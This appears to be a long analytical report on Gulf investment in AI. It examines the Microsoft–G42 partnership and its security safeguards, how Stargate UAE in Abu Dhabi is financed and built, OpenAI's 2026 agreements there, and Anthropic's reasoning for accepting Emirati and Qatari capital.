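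The Biden administration did much to arrange the deal. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, travelled to the UAE twice to discuss security, according to The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*. She told the newspaper that a country could not be "both in China's camp and our camp". The administration wanted to get Huawei out of the UAE, where the United States has a large military presence, by offering the country something better.

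Microsoft and G42 split the deal into phases. In the first, G42 could use and resell computing from Microsoft's data centre in the UAE, but Microsoft kept the chips. A second phase, which they had yet to negotiate, might give G42 advanced chips and model weights. Raimondo stressed that the agreement itself did not authorise the transfer of either.

Smith's board seat lets Microsoft see G42's plans and argue about them. It does not give Microsoft control, because one director for a minority shareholder cannot outvote a chairman whose firm is G42's parent company.

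### What the assurance agreement requires, and who can check

The security terms are in the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is a contract between Microsoft and G42. The American and Emirati governments advised on the text, and each company gives assurances to its own government, but the two governments signed no accord with each other.

Microsoft says the agreement holds both companies to American standards or better in cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. Press reports say G42 must also stop using Huawei telecoms equipment and get permission before sharing the technology with other governments or armed forces. They also say it may not use the technology for surveillance, which is a real restriction on a company that started in that business. *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*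 (2024), a Reuters article carried by Free Malaysia Today, reports that G42 must find out who its customers are and refuse to let Chinese firms train models on Microsoft's systems.

Microsoft can audit how G42 uses its technology. If it finds a breach, it can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft told Reuters that it could then seize G42's assets in many countries without going through an Emirati court. This matters because few people would expect a court in Abu Dhabi to rule against a company that the ruler's brother chairs.

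These powers are strong on paper, but Microsoft has reasons not to use them. It owns part of G42, sells to it and needs its goodwill for a building programme worth billions. If an auditor reported a serious breach, the report would damage Microsoft's investment, and Microsoft might lose the export licences for its own data centres. A month before the deal, a US government review board had also sharply criticised Microsoft's own security over a hack in which Chinese attackers obtained data from top American officials.

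Although the US government has no obvious right to enforce a contract it did not sign, it can refuse or revoke export licences and put G42 on the Entity List. These powers are a far larger threat than any penalty in London. But to use them well, the government has to know what G42 is doing, and for this it depends on the companies' reports, its own inspections and its spies.

Everyone else knows even less. As of May 2024, the companies had not made the safeguards public, and Michael McCaul, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the executive branch had not fully briefed Congress. Microsoft says it consulted members of both parties while drafting. Both statements can be true, but outsiders cannot use a private consultation to compare G42's conduct with its promises.

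### The record since 2024

In July 2024, G42's exit from China turned out to be less complete than it had sounded. Lunate had taken over the management of 42XFund from G42, and the fund still had stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, according to Bloomberg (2024). Lunate belongs to a conglomerate controlled by Royal Group and chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon, who also chairs G42.

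Bloomberg based its account of the takeover on anonymous sources, but the ownership of the companies is documented. It is less clear whether the transfer broke a promise, because Bloomberg could not establish exactly what G42 had promised to do with its Chinese assets. If G42 had promised only to give them up, it kept its promise. But if the Americans wanted to end the financial link between China and the people who run G42, the transfer did not achieve that.

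Two days after Bloomberg's report, McCaul and John Moolenaar, who had succeeded Gallagher, wrote to Sullivan. They said G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, including some trying to evade American sanctions and export controls (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They asked for a formal intelligence assessment before the second phase went ahead. They noted that the UAE's president had just been to Beijing and had reportedly discussed cooperation on AI. The letter did not name the entities or give evidence that G42 had broken its agreement with Microsoft.

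The most serious allegation concerns the period before that agreement. On 25 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that American agencies obtained intelligence in 2022 that G42 had given technology to Huawei, and that China had used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The technology reportedly included software to optimise the missiles' flight. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. It was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law.

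Some later accounts make the allegation sound firmer or more damning. A 2026 report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, *American National Security FOR SALE*, describes the technology as American, whereas Middle East Eye's summary calls it G42's. A 2025 brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, suggested that the United States might have helped to fund Chinese missiles, although Microsoft invested about two years after the alleged transfer. The brief, *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China Should Throw Sand*, acknowledged that the report of the transfer was unconfirmed, but still recommended that the administration review the intelligence and consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE.

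Instead, on 19 November 2025, less than four weeks after the missile report, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said that the department's export bureau would monitor compliance.

This approval is larger than it looks beside Microsoft's licences, which Microsoft counts in an older chip, the A100. Microsoft had permission for the equivalent of 21,500 A100s under Biden and another 60,400 under Trump, or 81,900 in all. One GB300 does the work of several A100s. If it replaces even three, G42's allowance is equivalent to 105,000 A100s, more than Microsoft's total for the country.

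### Did the partnership change G42?

Supporters of the deal say that it pulled G42 away from China. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called it a "positive development" in June 2024 because it had pushed out Huawei (Fortune, 2024). Even the House select committee accepted, in *Microsoft/G42 AI Partnership EXPLAINED* (2024), that G42 had announced a break with some of the Chinese entities after the committee's inquiry. G42 also has a strong commercial reason not to divert American chips, because its plans depend on them and a single proven case could end the supply.

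Most of the visible changes came before Microsoft's money, which complicates the argument. G42 reached its understanding with the Commerce Department in 2023, promised that December to drop Chinese hardware, and reported in February 2024 that it had sold its Chinese shares. The threat of punishment and the hope of getting chips seem to have prompted these changes, while the partnership probably did more to sustain them. Putting G42 on the Entity List, as Gallagher wanted, might have removed its reason to maintain the changes and sent it back to Huawei.

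Critics believe that Washington rewarded a company whose loyalties nobody can verify. They can point to the Lunate transfer, the missile report and executives with backgrounds in Emirati intelligence. The Lunate transfer is the strongest evidence, because it happened after G42 had promised to leave China and the ownership links are not in doubt. The missile report would be far more serious if true. But it describes conduct in 2022, so it cannot show that G42 broke its later promises, though it does bear on what kind of partner Washington chose.

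The chip licences are some evidence that G42 behaved well, because officials with access to secret intelligence granted them, but they are not proof. The licences for Microsoft's own data centres are weak evidence about G42 because Microsoft operates those sites. For the first of them, in 2024, the conditions kept out staff of any organisation with headquarters in China, according to Axios's sources (*Scoop*, 2024). The November 2025 approval is better evidence because G42 itself was the buyer.

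But officials may have had other reasons to approve it. The Senate Democrats' report, a partisan document, cites press reports that an entity linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Xiao and G42's general counsel then joined World Liberty's board. The report does not show that anyone exchanged a licence for the investment, and the administration also had a stated policy of selling American AI abroad. Still, the connection makes the approval weaker evidence that officials had examined G42 and found it trustworthy.

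The first view is more convincing on hardware and shareholdings, because G42 did give up Chinese business that it would otherwise have kept. The assurance agreement offers little help with what Sheikh Tahnoon's other companies do or what Emirati officials share with Beijing, because it binds G42 but not its parent, its sister companies or the state. G42's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, so the company is likely to stay on the American side for as long as the UAE thinks it worthwhile. Microsoft cannot predict how long that will be by auditing G42 for Huawei equipment.

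## How does Stargate UAE work, and who pays whom?

G42's turn away from China opened the way to Stargate UAE, the planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. Unlike OpenAI's projects in Norway, Britain and Argentina, it is close to opening and still has OpenAI as its intended user. The partners have announced their roles but almost none of the prices, so outsiders have to infer much of who pays whom from press reports and from OpenAI's data center sites in the United States.

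### A framework, a campus and a cluster

The American and Emirati governments announced the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" on 15 May 2025, while President Trump was visiting Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as a framework for cooperation on AI and other advanced technologies. The UAE promised strict measures to stop anyone diverting American technology, and the two governments agreed to improve checks on who uses the computing power. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times.

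In exchange, the UAE got the prospect of American chips, up to 500,000 a year according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push*. Sellers still need export licences under the framework, and Washington did not approve G42's purchase of up to 35,000 chips until that November.

On the same day, the two governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus on ten square miles of Abu Dhabi. G42 would build the campus, American companies would help operate it, and nuclear, solar and gas plants would power it. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

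Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the campus. In late 2025, G42 was still looking for users for the other four. G42 executive Talal Al Kaissi said the company was "in deep discussions" with other American hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*). Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) named Google and Microsoft, as well as the chip companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. After Iran's attacks on the Gulf in 2026, the UAE began to reconsider putting everything on one site, so the later gigawatts may be built elsewhere in the country.

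Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion. The first phase is 200 megawatts, due in 2026. The partners did not announce how many chips this would hold, but Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) gives an estimate from the analyst firm TrendForce that a server with 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts. If all the power goes to servers, the first phase has room for

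$$\frac{200{,}000 \text{ kW}}{140 \text{ kW}} \times 72 \approx 103{,}000 \text{ chips}.$$

### What each company does

Six companies launched the project on 22 May 2025. Their joint statement, *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), describes roles for most of them but contains no payment terms.

| Company | Role in the joint statement | What is known about the money |
|---|---|---|
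| G42 | Builds the cluster | Pays for the buildings; the rent it will charge is undisclosed |
| OpenAI | Operates the cluster with Oracle | Price, quantity and length of any lease undisclosed |
| Oracle | Operates the cluster with OpenAI | Fees, and whether it will own any chips, undisclosed |
| Nvidia | Supplies GB300 systems | Buyer and price undisclosed |
| Cisco | Supplies networking and security | Price undisclosed |
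| SoftBank | None specified | Whether it invests is undisclosed |

G42 works through subsidiaries. Khazna, which develops Stargate UAE, houses other companies' servers, and Core42 runs chips for cloud customers, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, is one of OpenAI's partners in the American Stargate, which may be the main reason it is part of Stargate UAE.

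"Operate" could mean running the building, maintaining the servers, or only running software on them. At OpenAI's American sites, Oracle supplies the machines and OpenAI is the customer. If the Abu Dhabi site follows that pattern, OpenAI will "operate" the cluster mainly by running its models there, and it will pay to use the cluster.

### From construction to rent

The first cost is construction. In May 2025, G42 said it was funding the buildings and that the partners had not finalised the rest of the project, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). It is unclear where G42's money comes from. Khazna has borrowed $2.62 billion from two Abu Dhabi banks for up to ten years, but Finance Middle East's *Khazna Data Centers secures $2.62 billion financing* mentions two new data centres in Abu Dhabi, one in Dubai and one in the emirate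 of Ajman, without connecting the loan to Stargate.

Chips and other equipment will probably cost more than the buildings. At Abilene in Texas, another Stargate site, eight buildings cost $1.4 billion each, or $11.2 billion in total, for a little over a gigawatt, according to an article in The Information quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. If costs in Abu Dhabi are similar, the buildings account for a little over a third of the $30 billion, and someone has to pay the remaining $19 billion or so for chips and other equipment.

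The partners have not disclosed who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's directory of data centres, describes them as "likely owned by G42 and used by OpenAI". This would differ from the Stargate site in New Mexico, where Oracle owns the chips, according to the directory's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. G42 was the buyer under the American licence of November 2025, which supports the guess that it owns the chips in the UAE. But the 35,000 chips covered by that licence would fill only about a third of the first phase. The rest would need further licences, for either G42 or Oracle.

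At Abilene, a developer called Crusoe builds the site, Oracle leases it for 15 years, and OpenAI rents the chips from Oracle. OpenAI's payments pass through Oracle to the site's owners, who use them to repay the bank. If the partners copied this in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would pay Oracle and Oracle would pay Khazna. If G42 owns the chips as well, more of the rent would go to G42, and Oracle might earn only a fee for running them. In both cases, much of OpenAI's money would end up in Abu Dhabi.

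Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion. If OpenAI rented this capacity on the same terms as the invented $1 billion data centre, which rented for $264 million a year, it would pay roughly $2 billion a year before electricity and staff. The true figure may well be lower, since buildings last much longer than five years and OpenAI may not take all of the capacity. A rent of $2 billion is nearly 6% of the revenue OpenAI expects for 2026. In return, OpenAI does not have to raise the $7.6 billion itself.

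The most important undisclosed term is whether OpenAI has signed a binding promise to rent. Its plans in Norway fell through because it hadn't signed one, and neither OpenAI's announcement nor the joint statement mentions one in Abu Dhabi. G42 may care less than an ordinary developer would, because it has state backing and could probably find another tenant. Neither document mentions a payment to OpenAI for taking part, so any revenue OpenAI earns from the UAE will presumably come from selling access to its models.

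### The matching investment in the United States

Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that the UAE promised to match every dollar it invests in Stargate UAE and the wider campus with a dollar for American AI infrastructure, including Stargate. A source told Axios that the total could reach $20 billion, with $8 billion to $10 billion going to each country, and that the money would come through G42.

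The partners' own wording is less specific. OpenAI listed "dual investments" without amounts. Under the joint statement, Emirati entities will expand their investments in American digital infrastructure, "in projects such as Stargate U.S." Neither text gives a ratio, a deadline or the name of an American site, or specifies whether the UAE will buy shares, lend money or own buildings. The dollar-for-dollar rule may well be in a private agreement, but press reports are the only public source for it.

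Even if Axios described the rule correctly, the amount the UAE would have to invest in the United States depends on who buys the chips, because only Emirati spending counts. It would be $30 billion if G42 paid for the whole $30 billion cluster, but about $11 billion if G42 paid only for the buildings and Oracle bought the chips. The figure of $8 billion to $10 billion is close to the $11 billion, but it is also close to Epoch AI's estimate for the first phase with chips included, so it cannot be used to tell who owns the chips.

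An Emirati investor in an American data centre will own part of it or lend to it, and will expect a return. OpenAI still benefits because it and its partners have less to raise elsewhere. According to ETCentric, the New York Times reported that G42 was expected to help pay for OpenAI's American data centres. The share of the matching money that will go to OpenAI's sites rather than other companies' is undisclosed.

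The investment may not be additional either. Earlier in 2025 the UAE had committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, as OpenAI noted in its announcement. Ten billion dollars is 0.7% of that sum, and the public wording doesn't rule out counting the same dollar towards both promises. If the UAE does so, it has agreed only to direct some of its planned American investment towards AI, which is useful to OpenAI but a much smaller concession than it sounds.

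### Who gets the computing

The Commerce Department announced that the campus's computing is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". It did not give percentages or say who would approve the providers. G42's Core42 is a cloud provider, so G42 could also use the computing if Core42 is approved.

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that G42 was to get roughly 20% of the chips, in an article that a reader posted on the IEEE ComSoc page. Out of 500,000 chips a year, that would be 100,000 for G42 and 400,000 for American companies operating in the UAE. The Journal also reported that American officials had discussed cutting off G42's direct access altogether. They decided against this for at least the first 35,000 chips, which they licensed in November.

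If G42 owns Stargate UAE's chips and OpenAI uses them, officials could count them in either G42's fifth or the American four-fifths. Epoch AI leaves this open, writing that "G42 and/or Oracle" can acquire 100,000 chips a year. That many chips would roughly fill the first phase of Stargate UAE, so if they come out of G42's share, G42 will have almost none left that year for its other customers.

OpenAI's share of the cluster is also undisclosed. EnterpriseAM reported that OpenAI was likely to be a major tenant of the campus. *Stargate UAE On Track for 2026 Launch* (2025), published by UAE Preferred, a site that promotes business between the US and the UAE, describes the cluster as dedicated to providing computing to American companies. But Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said in the joint statement that it would connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's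 most advanced models.

Both descriptions can be right. An American company could run its models on the machines and sell the results to Emirati ministries and banks. The ministries would get fast service and could keep their data in the country, but they would not control the models. Ellison called the project "a new standard for digital sovereignty", which overstates the UAE's control, since the cluster's users need American approval.

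### Did every resident get ChatGPT Plus?

Stargate UAE does not give every UAE resident a free ChatGPT Plus subscription. That story began when the project launched and Axios reported that the UAE would secure ChatGPT Plus subscriptions for its entire population. Other outlets repeated this, and many added that the subscriptions would be free.

OpenAI's announcement promised that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", but it did not mention Plus. Khaleej Times (2025), a Dubai newspaper, traced the rumour of free Plus access to this promise and found that the outlets reporting it had cited no direct source. On 28 May 2025, Emirates 24/7's *No Free ChatGPT Plus Subscriptions in the UAE* (2025) reported that, according to OpenAI, the agreement did not include free individual subscriptions. *ChatGPT Plus for everyone*, by the German technology site heise online, also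 reported that OpenAI had promised nationwide access but not a premium account for each resident.

However, a press account on the IEEE ComSoc page attributes to OpenAI a plan for a free "enhanced version of ChatGPT" in the UAE. Someone at OpenAI may therefore have made the plan sound more generous to reporters than the announcement did. But "enhanced" could mean adapted to the local language, which OpenAI offers all its partner countries, and the later corrections are more specific.

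The cost also makes the story unlikely. The UAE has about 11 million residents, and their subscriptions would come to about $2.6 billion a year at the full price of $20 a month. OpenAI would very likely have mentioned a sale of that size in its announcement. When Malta agreed to give its citizens ChatGPT Plus a year later, the agreement named the product.

What "nationwide" did mean is less clear, because anyone in the UAE could already use ChatGPT, free or paid. Emirates 24/7 expected the benefits to come gradually, as government offices, schools and health services adopted OpenAI's tools. The agreements that followed in 2026 fit this reading.

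### The agreements of November 2026

On 2 November 2026, Sam Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, and OpenAI signed four agreements. These agreements cover the use of OpenAI's models, so they should bring the company revenue, unlike Stargate UAE. Their prices are undisclosed.

The first deal is with the Abu Dhabi government, which is turning some of its policies and regulations into a form AI systems can read. According to *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI's models then help officials check applications for permits and certificates against the rules. Officials can trace each assessment back to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. A pilot is already running for food imports.

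The second is with Mubadala and Inception42, a subsidiary of G42. They will use AI to analyse investments, look for opportunities and assess risks. Mubadala is the customer in this deal, though some headlines made it sound like an investment in OpenAI. At about the same time, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing whether to join OpenAI's next financing round, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, but that is a separate transaction.

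A third agreement, on energy, includes energy companies. Altman said that AI "is going to transform the economics of the energy world". Abu Dhabi's oil and gas industry could become a large customer for OpenAI.

The last agreement may be worth the most. For five years, Inception42 will bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools in the UAE, and the two companies will build AI products together for large organisations. Inception42 also wants to automate 50% of federal government operations within two years, using systems that work with limited human intervention, according to Circuit's *Abu Dhabi's Inception42 installs AI agents across UAE government*. That plan is part of G42's work with Microsoft, and it goes much further than a permit checker that leaves every decision to an official.

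The contract with Inception42 makes G42 both a supplier to OpenAI in the UAE and a distributor of its models. G42 builds the data centre and probably owns chips that OpenAI will use. If G42 pays OpenAI for models while OpenAI pays G42 for computing, each can report revenue from the other even though the payments largely cancel out. The arrangement also gives OpenAI a strong reason to avoid falling out with G42, since a dispute over one contract could endanger the others.

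The permit project runs on chips in data centres inside the UAE, through what OpenAI calls its local inference service. By Epoch AI's count, Stargate UAE had no working capacity that month, so these chips are presumably elsewhere in the country. OpenAI can evidently serve at least a small government project locally without Stargate UAE, but it would need far more computing power to serve a whole country, or the half of the world's population that lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE.

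### Construction so far

Workers began clearing land for the first two buildings in June 2025, and a satellite image from 16 November shows both partly built, according to Epoch AI. In December, Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, said the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. More than 5,000 people were working on the site (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*).

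The project missed that date. By June 2026, the first phase of the campus was expected "before the end of this year" (TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026)). The Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah reported in September that Emirati state-backed companies had kept building the campus during the war with Iran, after taking measures to protect workers. That month, G42 told Reuters that work was going as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress".

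On 23 November 2026, Epoch AI still listed Stargate UAE as under construction. It projected that the first 200 megawatts would be running in December 2026 and the full gigawatt in January 2028. Both dates are uncertain because Epoch AI's latest satellite image of the site was a year old. It based the December date partly on progress at a similar data centre in Ajman, which was more than a year late. In October 2025, before the war, G42 expected construction of the full gigawatt to take another three years, until about October 2028.

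## Why did Anthropic decide to take Gulf money?

By mid-2025, OpenAI had Emirati backing for Stargate in the United States and an Emirati partner for the campus in Abu Dhabi. Anthropic had raised nothing from Gulf governments, and in 2024 it had reportedly refused to let Saudi investors buy its shares. In July 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. In the message, which he had not written for the public, he gave his reasons and the drawbacks he expected.

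### The sale of FTX's shares

Gulf investors first got a chance to buy into Anthropic through the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. FTX paid $500 million for Anthropic shares in 2021 and collapsed the following year. In February 2024 a US judge allowed its estate to sell the shares to help repay customers. FTX held 7.84% of Anthropic at the time, according to Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*.

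On 22 March 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic was considering several sovereign wealth funds as buyers but had ruled out Saudi Arabia. Anthropic's executives cited national security, according to one of CNBC's anonymous sources. Neither Anthropic nor FTX responded to Reuters' questions.

Court papers filed the same day listed the buyers. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* reports that the estate planned to sell 29.5 million shares to 24 investors. The largest buyer by far, the Abu Dhabi company ATIC Third International Investment, was to pay about $500 million for 16.6 million shares, or 56% of the shares on sale and nearly 3% of Anthropic. ATIC has ties to Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, Mubadala, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. Hussain Sajwani, a Dubai property developer, bought another $50 million of shares through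 his company DAMAC. He had a couple of hours to bid, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*.

All of this money went to FTX's estate, not to Anthropic. This is presumably why Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) could later describe Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had "previously ignored". But if Anthropic could rule out Saudi buyers, it presumably had some say over the others too, and it seems to have accepted a buyer linked to the government of Abu Dhabi.

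National security is a puzzling reason to refuse Saudi money but not Abu Dhabi's. Four months earlier, the New York Times had reported American intelligence warnings about G42, a company that Mubadala backs. Anthropic may have judged the two governments differently, or the estate may have needed a buyer as large as ATIC to get a good price for FTX's customers. In either case, Anthropic had ruled out only one country in 2024, not all authoritarian investors, and the sale brought it no cash.

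### Amodei on democracies and AI

Six weeks after the FTX filing, TIME asked Amodei how Anthropic, which had raised about $7 billion by then, would fund later generations of models. In the interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on Being an Underdog* (2024), he mentioned traditional investors, large computing companies and "miscellaneous other sources that we may not have thought of". He also said he was interested in having democratic governments lead the technology.

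He went further in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay he published later in 2024. He argued that democracies must be in a position to "set the terms" on which powerful AI arrives, because authoritarian states might otherwise overpower them and might use AI to abuse people in their own countries.

The essay does not forbid a lab to sell shares to an authoritarian state. A fund with 1% of a company and no board seat can set very few terms. The essay's argument about abuse is harder to reconcile with Gulf investment, because it concerns how a government treats its own residents, and a small state can abuse its residents just as a large one can.

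### The message of July 2025

Amodei's message went to employees on Slack, a workplace messaging service. WIRED obtained it, and other outlets quoted WIRED's extracts, among them Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*. Put in order, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Middle East has $100 billion or more of capital that could go into AI.
2. Without access to it, Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier".
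3. Rival labs already take this money. The attempt to prevent that collectively has failed, so a lab that refuses alone puts itself at a disadvantage.
4. The serious danger is that authoritarian governments will control AI hardware. A "narrowly scoped", "purely financial" investment does not give them that.
5. If investors ask for more than a financial stake, Anthropic can refuse.

The conclusion that Anthropic should seek the money also depends on the premise that the world is better off if Anthropic stays at the frontier. Amodei probably felt no need to defend that premise to his own staff.

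Amodei acknowledged that the investment would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He called this "a real downside", but thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He also expected the investors to gain "some soft power" because Anthropic would hope for their money in future rounds, which would make their further requests harder to resist. He worried that Anthropic might have to agree to some of those requests to get the largest sums.

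He also expected accusations of hypocrisy, which he treated as a "comms headache". Tangermann's *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic Saying It’s* quotes him describing the media as "always looking for hypocrisy, while also being very stupid". His contempt reflected badly on him when the message leaked, but he also made a substantive claim that his critics were confusing taking a government's money with giving it AI hardware.

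Amodei considered sales to the region a separate and easier matter. He called them a "pure positive" as long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its rules on acceptable use. The American Bazaar quotes him on the possible benefits to human health and economic development.

The extracts give Amodei's side of the internal debate, but outsiders do not know how employees replied, how many objected, or whether the plan changed as a result. The message is weak evidence of settled policy, because Amodei was writing informally to colleagues he wanted to persuade. In March 2026 he apologised for another leaked memo, which had called OpenAI's employees gullible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*).

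### Did Anthropic need the money?

The figure of $100 billion is believable for the region as a whole. Qatar's fund alone managed $524 billion in September 2025, though it had to spread that over many industries. But the figure overstates the benefit Amodei could fairly count, because it includes all the capital Gulf investors might put into AI, on any terms, and he proposed to take only money that came without conditions. By his own account, the largest sums might not be available that way, and he had no way of knowing how much unconditional money he could raise.

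Anthropic probably would not have fallen behind without Gulf money, either. In September 2025 it raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, with the Qatar Investment Authority as one of several significant investors. MGX was discussing an investment of "hundreds of millions" in the next round, according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). That round raised $30 billion, so even $900 million would have been 3% of it.

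Those figures were not available when Amodei wrote. Anthropic's latest round had been $3.5 billion, in March 2025, and he could not have known that investors would soon offer many times as much, so it was reasonable to want more bidders. But without the Gulf bidders, Anthropic would probably just have sold its shares at a lower price. If the September valuation had been 10% lower, Anthropic would have had to sell 7.9% of itself instead of 7.1% to raise the same $13 billion. Existing shareholders would have disliked that, but Anthropic would still have been a frontier lab.

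Amodei's case would be stronger if he had been thinking several years ahead. A company that expects to need hundreds of billions of dollars has reason to get to know the largest investors before it urgently needs their money. Anthropic now has computing commitments on that scale. It raised much of the money in its public offering, which was open to far more investors than a private round.

Another possible source of money is a coalition of democratic governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, argues that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that a coalition should pool its power generation and capital markets. This supports Amodei's view that the sums are too large for the usual sources. But Anthropic could not have used such a coalition in July 2025, because governments had not created one.

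Some critics who share Anthropic's worries about AI doubt Amodei's unstated premise that another well-funded frontier lab makes people safer. They argue that more money for one company tends to push the others to go faster. Amodei has some sympathy with this view, and told TIME that if AI stopped improving with scale, "in some ways that would be good for the world", because it would restrain every lab at once. But he argues that a single lab can't produce that restraint by holding back, and would lose its influence over safety if it tried. Whether he is right depends on how the other labs would respond.

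### The argument from rivals

Amodei was right that other labs were taking Gulf money, since MGX has stakes in OpenAI and xAI. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined President Trump on his tour of the Gulf in May 2025, but Anthropic did not. Amodei called the competition for Gulf favour a "race to the bottom" and wrote that "we're now stuck with it as an individual company".

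If Anthropic had refused Gulf money and other labs had not, Gulf funds could have invested the same money in its competitors. The funds would still have owned stakes in frontier labs, and Anthropic, which takes safety seriously, would have had less capital.

Taken alone, though, the argument from rivals' conduct would justify almost anything. By the same reasoning, Anthropic should put data centres in Abu Dhabi because OpenAI does. Amodei rejected that in the same message, so he cannot have thought a rival's conduct was enough to make something acceptable. It can help justify a choice only when the harm is modest and one company's refusal would not prevent it. A financial stake meets that test only if it does little harm, so the argument depends mostly on the premise about narrow investments.

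Amodei's message also left out Anthropic's effect on the race, and does not seem to have treated the company as one of the firms that sets the norm. While Anthropic stayed out, an OpenAI employee who disliked Gulf money could point to a successful lab that managed without it. Anthropic's decision made that argument harder to make, and gave the next lab one more rival to cite as a reason for taking the money.

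### Can capital be separated from computing?

The distinction is sound as far as the security of the technology is concerned. If QIA buys new Anthropic shares, Anthropic can spend the money on a data centre in Texas, which would be subject to American law and protected by Anthropic's own guards. Amodei feared that authoritarian governments could use AI to gain "military dominance" or leverage over democracies, and hardware is much more useful for that than owning a few percent of a company.

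The separation is less complete when the investor makes a profit. DAMAC bought its FTX shares at about the same price as ATIC. Forbes values Sajwani's whole holding at $1.9 billion, according to Gulf News, and attributes nearly three-quarters of it to the FTX sale. That is about $1.4 billion on an outlay of $50 million, a 28-fold gain. (Sajwani himself values the holding at $3 billion.) At the same rate, ATIC's $500 million would have become

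$$\$500\text{ million} \times 28 = \$14\text{ billion},$$

if it kept all its shares, which is not publicly known. That is nearly half the reported cost of Stargate UAE. Abu Dhabi is rich enough to build the campus without Anthropic, and it still needs American export licences for the chips. But "enriching dictators" can mean paying for the same computing capacity that Amodei did not want them to have.

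The same investors also own data centres. In October 2025, MGX joined a group buying Aligned Data Centres for about $40 billion, according to The National (2026). If Anthropic rented space in the United States from a company like Aligned, the chips would be as safe as at any other American site, but MGX would own part of both Anthropic and its landlord. Amodei's condition concerns where the hardware is, so it would not prevent this kind of dependence.

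The premise addresses the worry about losing control of the technology much better than the worry about influence over decisions. Amodei seems to have recognized this, since he conceded the point about soft power.

### "Hold firm if they ask"

Amodei's plan for limiting investors' soft power was to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to other things, and then to "hold firm if they ask". Anthropic can refuse a request most easily when other investors are waiting, so an investor who wants something would do better to ask when none are. When Amodei made this promise in July 2025, he could not predict how much money Anthropic would later need, and he had just explained that its need was already great enough to override an earlier reluctance.

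The plan also assumes that someone will ask for concessions. But an employee might leave the UAE out of a paper on authoritarian AI because a funding round is coming up, without anyone having asked. To guard against this, Anthropic would need safeguards as well as resolve, such as a list of concessions it will never make, or a rule that keeps staff who deal with investors out of policy work. No such safeguard appears in the published extracts.

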